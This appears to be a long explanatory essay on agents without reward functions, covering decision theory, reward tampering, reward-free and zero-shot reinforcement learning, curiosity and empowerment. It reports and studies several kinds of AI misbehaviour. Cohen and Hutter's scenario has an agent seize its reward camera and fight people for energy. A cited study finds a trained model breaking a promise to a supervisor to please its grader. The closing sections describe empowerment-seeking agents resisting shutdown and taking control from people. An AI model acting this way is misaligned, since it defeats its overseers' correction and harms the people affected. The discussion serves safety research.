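# Agents without a reward function, and utility that is not a computable function

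## Reward, utility and preference, and why some researchers want to do without reward

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything capable of deliberation and action, usually a person but sometimes a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard view that an agent's beliefs and desires together determine what it chooses, and notes that some philosophers dispute it. Formal theories represent these desires with numbers. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. It uses a reward, a number that the program receives at each step and learns to accumulate. Decision theory uses a utility, a number for each way the world could be.

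Some researchers have proposed agents that learn or act without reward. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, has used the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory to argue that a rational agent's utility need not be computable from a complete description of the world.

### The loop of action and reward

At each time step the agent sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In the version that *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out, each action is a function of everything that has passed between the two so far. That record of actions and observations is the history (the reward counts here as one of the things observed), and a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history is its policy. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually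 discounted so that later ones count for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* quotes, is that all goals and purposes fit this form.

Suppose a cleaning robot has a dust sensor. It receives a reward of 1 at every step when the sensor registers no dust and 0 otherwise, and it runs for 100 steps with no discounting. Cleaning the room takes 20 steps, after which the floor stays clean, so cleaning earns a return of 80. Sticking tape over the sensor takes one step and earns 99, so taping earns more reward than cleaning. But if the owner's utility is the number of steps on which the floor is clean, cleaning has a utility of 80 and taping has a utility of 0. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion,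 Survival, and Intelligent Agents* calls the general form of the tape a "delusion box", an arrangement that lets an agent alter its own inputs in any way it chooses.

Reward depends on what reaches the agent, but utility can also depend on things the agent never observes. A utility function assigns a real number either to each world, meaning a complete description that settles every question, or to each infinite history, and a rational agent maximises its expected value. A utility function on histories can give lower utility to a robot taping over its sensor, because histories include actions. It cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only under the sofa, where the sensor never points, but a utility function on worlds can. A robot with a utility function on worlds still has to guess the state of the floor from its readings, but it no longer has an incentive to tape over the sensor, since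 it can predict that the floor will stay dirty and that it will no longer be able to see the dirt.

### Utility from preferences

If no wire delivers utility to the agent, it has to come from somewhere else, and the usual answer is preference, the agent's ranking of its options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result in 1947. Their options are lotteries, such as a 70% chance of a clean floor and a 30% chance of a filthy one, and they put four conditions on the ranking:

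- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a function on outcomes whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery the agent prefers. We can build this function by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the robot's owner is indifferent between a half-clean floor for certain and the 70–30 gamble above, the half-clean floor has a utility of 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and the preferences fix the rest. The theorem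 doesn't require the agent to represent these utilities or care about them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage derived them from preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In Savage's theorem, the agent chooses among acts, which are functions from states of the world to consequences. One of the states is true, but the agent does not know which. Savage showed that if preferences among acts satisfy a longer list of axioms, they yield both a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence. For example, an agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry treats rain as more likely. One of the axioms requires the agent to keep this preference whatever the prize is.

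*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* counts results of this kind as the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational choices maximise expected utility, because they start from seemingly modest constraints on preference. They also show that utility in this sense summarises an agent's coherent preferences, so nobody can remove it without changing those preferences, whereas reward is an input that an engineer can disconnect.

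### The complaints against reward

One complaint is that nobody knows how to write most human goals as a number. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify, so AI systems pursue objectives that differ from what people meant. The common result is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. Marklund and colleagues grant that most known examples are benign and that designers can typically repair the objective. But they argue that for far more capable systems in complex environments, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe.

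One suggested alternative to reward is to tell the machine what to do in words. In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, a researcher on the safety of reinforcement learning, asked where an instruction to make the world better would go in the program that selects the actions. Language models now act on such instructions every day, but this still depends on numerical scores, which their developers used for part of the training that taught them to do so.

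This complaint applies to utility as much as to reward. Anyone writing out a utility function for a household robot, let alone for a government, would run into the same problems.

Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne object to reward in particular. Their paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022) assumes that the problem of writing down the goal is already solved. Cohen and Hutter retell the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and is always right. A camera films the display, and the number it records becomes the agent's reward. The agent has to learn from experience what its reward depends on. Its experience so far fits both what Cohen calls the distal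 model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and what he calls the proximal model, in which reward equals the number the camera records.

Holding a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera tests whether the reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The reward matches the number on the paper. The agent then acts to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever, and it can always make that slightly more certain by using more energy to guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would compete with the agent for every joule of energy and would lose.

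The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen went through one at a time on Hear This Idea:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen's illustration is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds each. To do well it must spend the early rounds working out what earns points.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce such agents but does not think it inevitable, having designed one for which the assumption fails.
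3. It does not start out overwhelmingly biased towards the distal model. A chess program probably does, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth and a computer that simulates the game.
4. The experiment costs little compared with what the agent stands to gain. This fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards.
5. Some course of action would let the agent take control of its reward for good, and the agent can find it. Cohen suggests shutting the agent in a sealed room with the person who rewards it, and having it count only the rewards that come before the door opens.
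6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Several of these are assumptions about how capable the agent is, and a reader who doubts that such machines are coming can reject the argument on that basis. For other readers, the bias towards the distal model matters most. If training reliably produces agents that care about the box and never seriously consider the camera, the argument fails.

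In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on the website TurnTrout, Alex Turner considers algorithms that directly adjust a neural network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In these algorithms, reward changes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern trash, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns that the button produces reward, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because it has no history of acting for the sake of reward and can foresee that a robot that came to care about buttons would put away less trash. Turner also rejects the inference from "we select for reward" to "we get agents that want reward". Selecting for reward equally selects for whatever goes along with reward, and evolution selected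 for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

Cohen answered both points. An agent that faces new tasks has to treat some observation as evidence of what it should be doing, whether or not that observation is called "reward", and the observation arrives through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with. Evolution is slow and can test a policy only by having some creature live it out, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy against imagined sperm banks in advance. Cohen added that the disagreement is partly verbal, since a program described as wanting to win at chess and one described as believing that reward comes from winning at chess can be the same machine. The second description, which is Cohen's, makes it easier to see how large a bias the machine must have.

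Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, also disagreed with Turner, arguing in the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner had argued that a system could not come to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward is. Turner withdrew that argument in a later essay on TurnTrout, since language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a system that reliably prefers reward to finishing its task and interferes with the reward signal to get it.

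A different reply would reject the argument at the step involving the sheet of paper. de Font Reaulx proposes that reward is evidence about value, which the mind is trying to estimate, just as the image on the retina is evidence about distance. Reward that an agent manufactures for itself is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. On this view, the agent in Cohen's story learns from its experiment that the camera can mislead it, and has no reason to start pursuing the camera's reading for its own sake. That seems right, but it assumes that the agent already aims at something beyond the signal, and a designer would still have to supply that aim.

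### Do trained models try to please their grader?

Experiments are needed to determine how strong the bias is in present systems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research investigated whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to seek high scores from their grader, the automated process that evaluates their outputs. This is difficult to test because a model that seeks high scores and a model that seeks what its users want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the users want.

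Their way round it was to change what the model believes. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers took the difference between them:

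gap = (rate of compact lists when the grader favours them and users do not) − (rate when users favour them and the grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the opposing party's. The documents need to cover both parties, because if they covered only the grader, a model devoted to its users might infer that users like compact lists too, and write them for that reason.

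Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They compared four parties in all six possible pairings: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law as a control. For each pairing they used three neutral points of coding style, with the preferences assigned in both directions. This required 36 retrained models per stage, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late stages in every pairing that included the grader, while the gaps in the other pairings changed comparatively little. The growth was pronounced on short Python problems but mixed on longer programming exercises, and the researchers do not know why.

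They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. When the documents had taught the late-stage model that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. With the preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For the early-stage model, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late-stage model had broken the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so most of the difference came from the copy taught that the grader rewards honesty. That copy apparently became honest because it had learned that honesty would score well.

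Two checks support the measure. The researchers trained three models, each to please one known party, and the method identified the right party in nearly every test. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap on list style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one built on Kimi K2.5. Training a model to cheat does not have to widen this gap. As the team points out in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a model can cheat out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all.

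These results count against the optimistic version of Turner's view, on which training mostly instils the goals that the designers had in mind. By the end of this run, the model's beliefs about what the grader wanted had a large influence on what it did. But the results fall well short of Cohen's conclusion. No model here experimented to find out where its reward came from, and breaking a promise to finish a task is not interference with the reward signal, which is what Turner's prediction concerns. The measure also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks.

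### Whether to drop reward, and whether utility must be computable

An agent that receives no reward can still have a utility function that a program evaluates. Suppose a designer gives the cleaning robot a program that scores predicted states of the floor, and the robot chooses whichever plan leads to the best predicted score. The robot has a utility function but receives no reward at any step. Whether an agent needs reward is therefore a separate question from whether its utility must be computable, meaning that some program could calculate it to any requested accuracy from finitely many symbols of the world's description. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage leave the second question open. They establish that a utility function exists for any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but a function can exist even if no program computes it.

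## Agents that learn an environment before they are given a goal

An agent can learn its surroundings before it receives a goal because the effects of its actions do not depend on the goal. A door opens onto the same corridor whether the person pushing it is looking for the kitchen or the exit. Researchers have built a family of methods that work in this order. One practical motive is that designers usually arrive at a reward by trial and error, and standard reinforcement learning requires them to retrain the agent after every revision.

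### Exploring with no reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent moves around its environment and records what happens, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function and must produce a near-optimal policy from those records alone, without acting again. The same records must work for any reward function, including one chosen to make the task difficult.

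The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent passes through it in episodes of fixed length. At the start it does not know how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, it makes up a reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on this reward, which produces policies that are good at reaching the state.
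2. It alters each of these policies to choose an action at random on arrival, so that the agent tries everything there.
3. The agent runs policies drawn at random from the whole collection and records every transition.
4. From these records, it estimates the probability that each action leads from each state to each other state.
5. When someone supplies a reward, a planning algorithm finds the best policy for the estimated probabilities.

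So the exploring agent does pursue rewards, but the algorithm invents them, and they contain no information about what anyone will eventually want. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), which extends the approach to environments too large for a table, also has the agent explore by maximising a reward that the algorithm computes for itself. (Curiosity, in which an agent seeks out what it cannot yet predict, is another way to explore.)

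The agent can know little about states that every policy rarely reaches, because they add little to the expected total reward. If the best policy for reaching a state succeeds one time in a million, and an episode has 100 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, the state can add at most 0.0001 to that total. For the remaining states, the agent's records are good enough that the predicted return of any policy, under any reward, is close to its true return. The return of the policy with the best prediction is therefore below that of the best policy by at most about twice the prediction error.

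Jin and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − p, every policy the algorithm returns comes within ε of the best possible expected total reward. The exploration takes at most this many episodes:

c × [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε]

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and c a fixed constant. The factor ι is log(SAH/(pε)), which grows slowly. The first term is the exploration needed to record enough transitions, and the second is the exploration needed to learn to reach the states. When ε is small, the first term is much larger, so halving the permitted shortfall roughly quadruples the exploration.

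They also proved that any algorithm with this guarantee needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, while an agent given one reward in advance needs only about SAH²/ε². Doubling the number of states therefore doubles the number of episodes for an agent with one known reward and quadruples it for an agent that must be ready for any reward. This is because preparing for any reward requires learning the probability of each result of an action separately, whereas with one known reward the agent only has to learn how good the results are on average.

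*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the high powers of H in the first bound to the algorithm's learning about one state at a time. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improves the bound with an algorithm that reduces the error in the predicted value of every policy under every reward at once.

### Counting future visits

An agent of this kind still has to plan again for each new reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning also tries to remove that step. Its definition in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to act well under a new reward without further training, explicit planning or substantial computation.

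Many of these methods rest on a count of future visits. Fix a policy and a starting state s. For any state s′, add up the probabilities that the agent is in s′ now, after one step, after two steps and so on, discounting each step by a further factor of γ:

M(s, s′) = P(in s′ now) + γ P(in s′ after 1 step) + γ² P(in s′ after 2 steps) + …

Peter Dayan introduced these counts in 1993 and called them the "successor representation". In a continuous space an agent may never return to exactly the same point, so the more general successor measure counts the discounted time it spends in each region.

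The value of a policy, meaning its expected return, is the count times the reward, summed over all states:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

This is the ordinary return, with rewards added up state by state instead of moment by moment. We add up everything the agent will collect in the first state, then everything it will collect in the second, and so on.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent in state A can either stay there or go to state B, which it can never leave. If it always stays, its count for A is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and its count for B is 0. If it goes at once, its count for A is 1, for the first moment, and its count for B is 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. If A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 3, staying is worth 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2 and going is worth 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 4, so the agent should go. If we swap the rewards, staying is worth 6 and going is worth 4, so it should stay. The agent switches policy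 without relearning anything about the environment. It should go whenever B's reward is higher than A's, and these two pairs of counts are enough to find the best policy for any reward on the two states.

Larger environments are harder because every policy has its own counts. Di Ventura and colleagues run a small comparison in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells and four actions. This grid has 4¹⁰⁴ (about 4 × 10⁶²) policies, even if we consider only those that always take the same action in the same cell. One response is to keep the counts for a modest set of policies. When a reward arrives, the agent works out what each of these policies is worth, and in each state takes the action that looks best according to any of them. The resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the set, but it may be far from the best possible if none of them is suitable.

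### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, found a way to learn the counts for a whole continuum of policies together. Each policy has a label z, which is a list of d numbers. Two neural networks each produce a further list of d numbers. The forward network f takes a state, an action and a label, and the backward network b takes a state (in the original version, a state and an action). If we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, we get approximately the count of future visits to s′ for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows policy z:

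f(s, a, z) · b(s′) ≈ M(s, a, s′)

This leaves out a correction for how common s′ is in the training data. In each state, policy z takes the action with the highest f(s, a, z) · z. When a reward arrives, the agent sets z to the average, over its recorded states, of b(s) times the reward at s.

This works because, for that z, the product f(s, a, z) · z is the sum of counts times rewards, which is the value of taking action a and then following policy z. Policy z already takes the action with the highest value in every state, which makes it optimal.

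In the two-state example, we can let b(A) be (1, 0) and b(B) be (0, 1), so that z is the list of rewards. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 3 and policy z goes to B. Then f for going is (1, 1), which scores 4. For staying one step and then going, f is (1.5, 0.5), which scores 3. Going scores higher, so policy z does go to B, as we supposed. With the rewards swapped, the policy that stays passes the same test, because staying scores 6 and going scores 4.

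Training needs no reward from the environment. At each step the program draws a random z, a recorded transition from s to a next state, and an unrelated recorded state s′. It then adjusts both networks to bring the count of visits to s′ from s closer to γ times the count from the next state, plus 1 if s and s′ are the same. (For the agent that stays in A, this is the equation 2 = 1 + 0.5 × 2.)

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. With the best choice of d, it matched methods trained specifically to reach goals. After training, it could also take on tasks that those methods could not. They made the agent go to one place and avoid another by subtracting a multiple of the second place's backward list from the first's, and made it go to the nearer of two places by adding the two lists. When d was too small, the representation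 blurred nearby states together. With d = 25 in the simplest maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

The guarantee of optimality holds only if the counts are exact. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that exact counts require d to be at least the number of states times the number of actions, which is 416 for the four-room grid and infinite for a robot with continuous joints. With any smaller d, the predicted values can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. An agent with wrong values can still choose the right action. In the two-state example, a single number, A's reward minus B's, is enough to choose correctly, although it isn't enough to predict what the choice is worth. But in general, an agent with inexact counts is not guaranteed to choose correctly.

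Training may also fail to converge, because the counts and the policies depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues trained the method on an environment with three states, where they could calculate the right answer, and the method still had not reached that answer after 100,000 training steps. They show that the usual proof of convergence does not apply, but they do not prove that the method would never converge.

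The proposed remedy is to learn the counts for a single policy, the one that produced the recorded data. Given a reward, the agent chooses the action that would be best if it followed that policy from then on. In the three-state environment, this version's errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps. But if a large reward lies behind two doors and the recorded policy rarely opened the second, the agent will place little value on opening the first.

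In practice this weakness often mattered less than the gain in stability. The simpler version was best or close to best of seven methods on five of ten sets of simulated control tasks. On a four-legged robot it scored an average of 645, against 246 for the original method. On a walking robot it scored slightly lower than the original, 379 against 400. It did badly at moving a single cube to a goal position, scoring 3 against 30 for a method that learns how far apart states are in time.

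### Whether random rewards count as rewards

Touati and Ollivier say their training phase uses no rewards. Di Ventura and colleagues classify it as "pseudo reward-free", because each random z stands for a random reward and training optimises the policy for that reward. They reserve "reward-free" for training that never maximises any reward, such as learning the counts for policies chosen another way.

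An agent trained without any rewards cannot tell from counts alone which reward a policy is best for, so it has to search through its policies when a reward arrives. An agent trained on random rewards has already paired policies with rewards and can look up the answer at once. The simpler method of Zheng and colleagues is reward-free and needs no search, but it loses the guarantee of an optimal policy. In the four-room grid, Di Ventura and colleagues found that the methods they compared had total errors of similar size but from different sources.

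By this standard, the exploration phase in Jin and colleagues' method is not strictly reward-free either, since it maximises a separate invented reward for each state and step. This seems a minor flaw in an agent that is supposed to do without reward, because an invented reward does not have to come from the outside world and does not represent anyone's wishes.

The choice of random rewards does affect performance. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) applies forward-backward learning to tasks with several competing objectives, such as a robot's speed and energy use. The user decides how to weigh the objectives only after training. The unmodified method did poorly compared with existing ones, probably because random exploration doesn't favour the states that matter for these objectives. Chen and colleagues then drew the labels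 z from random weightings of the actual objectives, and added a training signal from the rewards that the agent observed. With these changes the method clearly beat the best earlier ones on a standard set of tasks. However, the modified method uses rewards during training to give the agent a good deal of information about what its users might want.

### Goals in place of rewards

Goal-conditioned learning narrows the range of possible tasks to reaching a given state. The policy receives the current state and a goal state, and it is trained to reach whatever goal it receives. The value of an action is the discounted probability of being at the goal, which is the visit count for that state multiplied by 1 − γ. In the two-state example with B as the goal, going scores 0.5 and staying scores 0. A goal is therefore equivalent to a reward given in only one state. Such an agent cannot accept an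 instruction like "reach this place, but keep away from that one" unless its designers prepared it for such tasks.

Contrastive learning obtains these scores by sorting states into those that follow from an action and those that do not. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for a goal. The program takes a state from a recorded trajectory, the action the agent took there, and a state it reached later. Training moves the lists for this pair closer together, and moves the state-action list away from the lists for states on other trajectories. A third network, the policy, learns to choose actions whose lists are close to the goal's list. The recordings supply all the labels, because any state the agent reached later counts as a goal it could reach from the earlier state.

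Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, asked whether this kind of learning improves with much deeper networks. Reinforcement learning for simulated robots typically uses two to five layers, and earlier attempts to add more had gained little. Wang and colleagues trained networks of 4 to 64 layers on ten tasks involving a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, with no demonstrations or rewards. To keep the deep networks trainable, they used standard techniques such as residual connections, which let each block of layers adjust its input instead of replacing it. They then measured how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode the agent spent near its goal. Six of the ten tasks gave these averages:

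| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The largest ratios come from tasks on which the shallow network almost always failed, so they exaggerate how good the deep network is. In the big maze, the humanoid with a 64-layer network spent only about 6% of its time near the goal. The result for the humanoid without a maze is more impressive, because the agent went from hardly ever reaching its goal to spending most of the episode there.

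Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the wall in the U-shaped maze. Results in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Training took 134 hours at that depth, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

Wang and colleagues also investigated why depth helps. They had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. So the deep networks explored more widely and learned more from the resulting data. Depth gave little or no benefit to the standard reward-based algorithms they tried. It also didn't reliably help when the contrastive agent learned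 from a fixed set of recorded experience. In two of three such environments, performance fell sharply as the networks grew from 4 to 64 layers.

These agents received no reward, but their designers still gave them some guidance. The designers decided which features of a state make up a goal, such as the position of the robot's body but not the angle of its elbow. They also chose the range of goals that the agents practised on.

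### What someone still has to supply

An agent trained with any of these methods still needs to be given a reward or a goal. In the two-state example, the counts are (2, 0) for staying and (1, 1) for going, and the counts alone don't make either choice better. A forward-backward agent without a z has many policies but no basis for choosing among them. It may act on invented rewards during exploration, but these stop mattering once exploration ends.

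Postponing the choice lets a designer write down a reward, watch what the agent does with it, and try another without training again, which makes mistakes easier to correct when they show up in a harmless test. Michael Cohen's argument that an advanced agent would seize control of its reward also depends on the agent having to learn from experience what its reward depends on. If a person supplies the reward as an explicit function of states, the agent has no reason to test whether the camera or the magic box matters. But forward-backward agents can also estimate z from samples of a reward that they observe, and if the box and the camera agree in every sample, the agent again can't tell which one the reward depends on.

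Waiting to supply a reward function does not fix a bad one. If the cleaning robot's owner supplies the dust-sensor reward only after the robot has explored its room, the robot can immediately work out that taping over the sensor yields more reward than cleaning. A robot that knows its environment better finds this strategy sooner. A goal state can fail in the same way. If the owner specifies the goal as a camera image of a clean floor, the robot can reach it by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera.

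## Agents driven by curiosity, by control or by expected observations

An agent that has only explored its surroundings still needs someone to give it a reward or a goal. Some researchers have looked instead for an objective that the agent can compute from its own beliefs and model of the world. It might try to learn as much as possible, to keep as much control as possible over what happens next, or to receive the observations its model predicts. Most of this work aims to improve exploration or to explain why animals act as they do. Whether such an agent would also do something people want done depends on the objective.

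### Seeking information without getting stuck on noise

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its environment as well as possible. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about how the environment works and a probability for each, and it revises these probabilities after every observation. To make it seek knowledge, a designer has to define a numerical measure of knowledge.

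Surprise is the simplest choice. The entropy of an outcome measures how unpredictable it is, from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin, and higher for outcomes with more possibilities. An agent can look for observations with high entropy. Or it can look for information gain, which is the fall in the entropy of its own beliefs about which hypothesis is true:

information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

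Suppose an agent has a silver coin that it knows is fair and a copper coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. A toss of the silver coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The copper coin lands heads with probability ¾, so its toss has an entropy of only 0.81 bits. An agent that seeks surprise therefore keeps tossing the silver coin forever and learns nothing. But a toss of the copper coin cuts the agent's uncertainty about that coin from 1 bit to an average of 0.69 bits, an expected gain of 0.31 bits, while a toss of the silver coin provides no information. An agent that seeks information therefore tosses the copper coin until it is nearly sure whether the coin is fair.

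We can also write the expected gain as a difference between two entropies of the observation:

expected gain = H(observation) − average H(observation, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true)

This is 1 − 1 = 0 for the silver coin and 0.81 − ½(1 + 0) = 0.31 for the copper coin. Pure noise is just as unpredictable to an agent that knows the truth, so it appears in both terms and cancels.

Orseau's 2011 agent sought surprise. This does no harm in a deterministic environment, because an agent that knew the truth could predict everything and nothing would surprise it. It fails when the environment is noisy. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and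 Hutter, 2013) replaced surprise with information gain and showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information. The new agent also avoids traps it cannot escape. An agent that only wanted to predict well might walk into a room where nothing ever changes, but an information-seeking agent would learn nothing there. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

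Practical programs cannot keep track of every hypothesis, so many reward the agent for errors in its predictions, which again draws it to the static on the television. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) points to recent methods that reward improvement in prediction instead. Static produces large errors, but they never shrink, so the agent gets no reward for watching it.

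Another advantage of seeking knowledge, according to Orseau, is that the agent cannot fake it. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can feed itself high rewards. A knowledge-seeking agent would already know whatever it put in the box, so it would learn nothing by reading it back. Orseau suspected that no other non-trivial utility function has this property. The argument assumes that the agent's memory is safe from tampering. If a program computes information gain from the memory's current contents, the agent could erase a fact and learn it again.

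*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents driven by curiosity, replaces their reward with a utility function on histories. The utility of each step is the information the agent gains in it. People can influence what the agent investigates by choosing its hypotheses. If these concern the causes of a disease, the agent will study the disease. But it has no reason to cure anyone once it knows how the cure works, and it would infect people if that were the most informative experiment. Similarly, a cleaning robot with this objective would stop vacuuming once it knew what vacuuming does, even if the floor were still dirty.

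### Control over what happens next

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry into its future state:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present state, A is the action and S′ is the next state. The mutual information I is the number of bits of information that the next state provides about the action. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, so the formula uses the probabilities p(a) that maximize I.

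If actions have no random effects, the best probabilities make every reachable state equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. On a grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, it can reach five cells in one step from open space, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The gap is wider over two steps, with 13 reachable cells from open space (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits).

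An agent that maximises empowerment leaves corners, keeps its battery charged and picks up keys. Static on a detuned television does not attract it, because its actions make no difference to the static and so gain it no empowerment. But if the picture on a working television counts as part of the state, a remote control with 1,000 channels gives the agent about 10 bits of empowerment, and it may keep hold of the remote indefinitely. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on which differences between states the designer decides to count.

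An agent that has been switched off has only one possible future, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that maximises its future empowerment therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to take control of things that people control now, because the formula leaves out what they lose.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that agents built to maximise reward also end up maximising empowerment. Their subject is Self-AIXI, a learning version of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions by averaging over many candidate policies. Hayashi and Takahashi show that an approximate measure, variational empowerment, splits into two parts:

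variational empowerment = information that outcomes carry about actions − divergence between the average policy and the optimal one

As the agent learns, the divergence falls to zero. They conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that a universal agent seeks power partly for the sake of control itself. Earlier accounts, including one by Alex Turner and colleagues, explained power-seeking only as a means to more reward.

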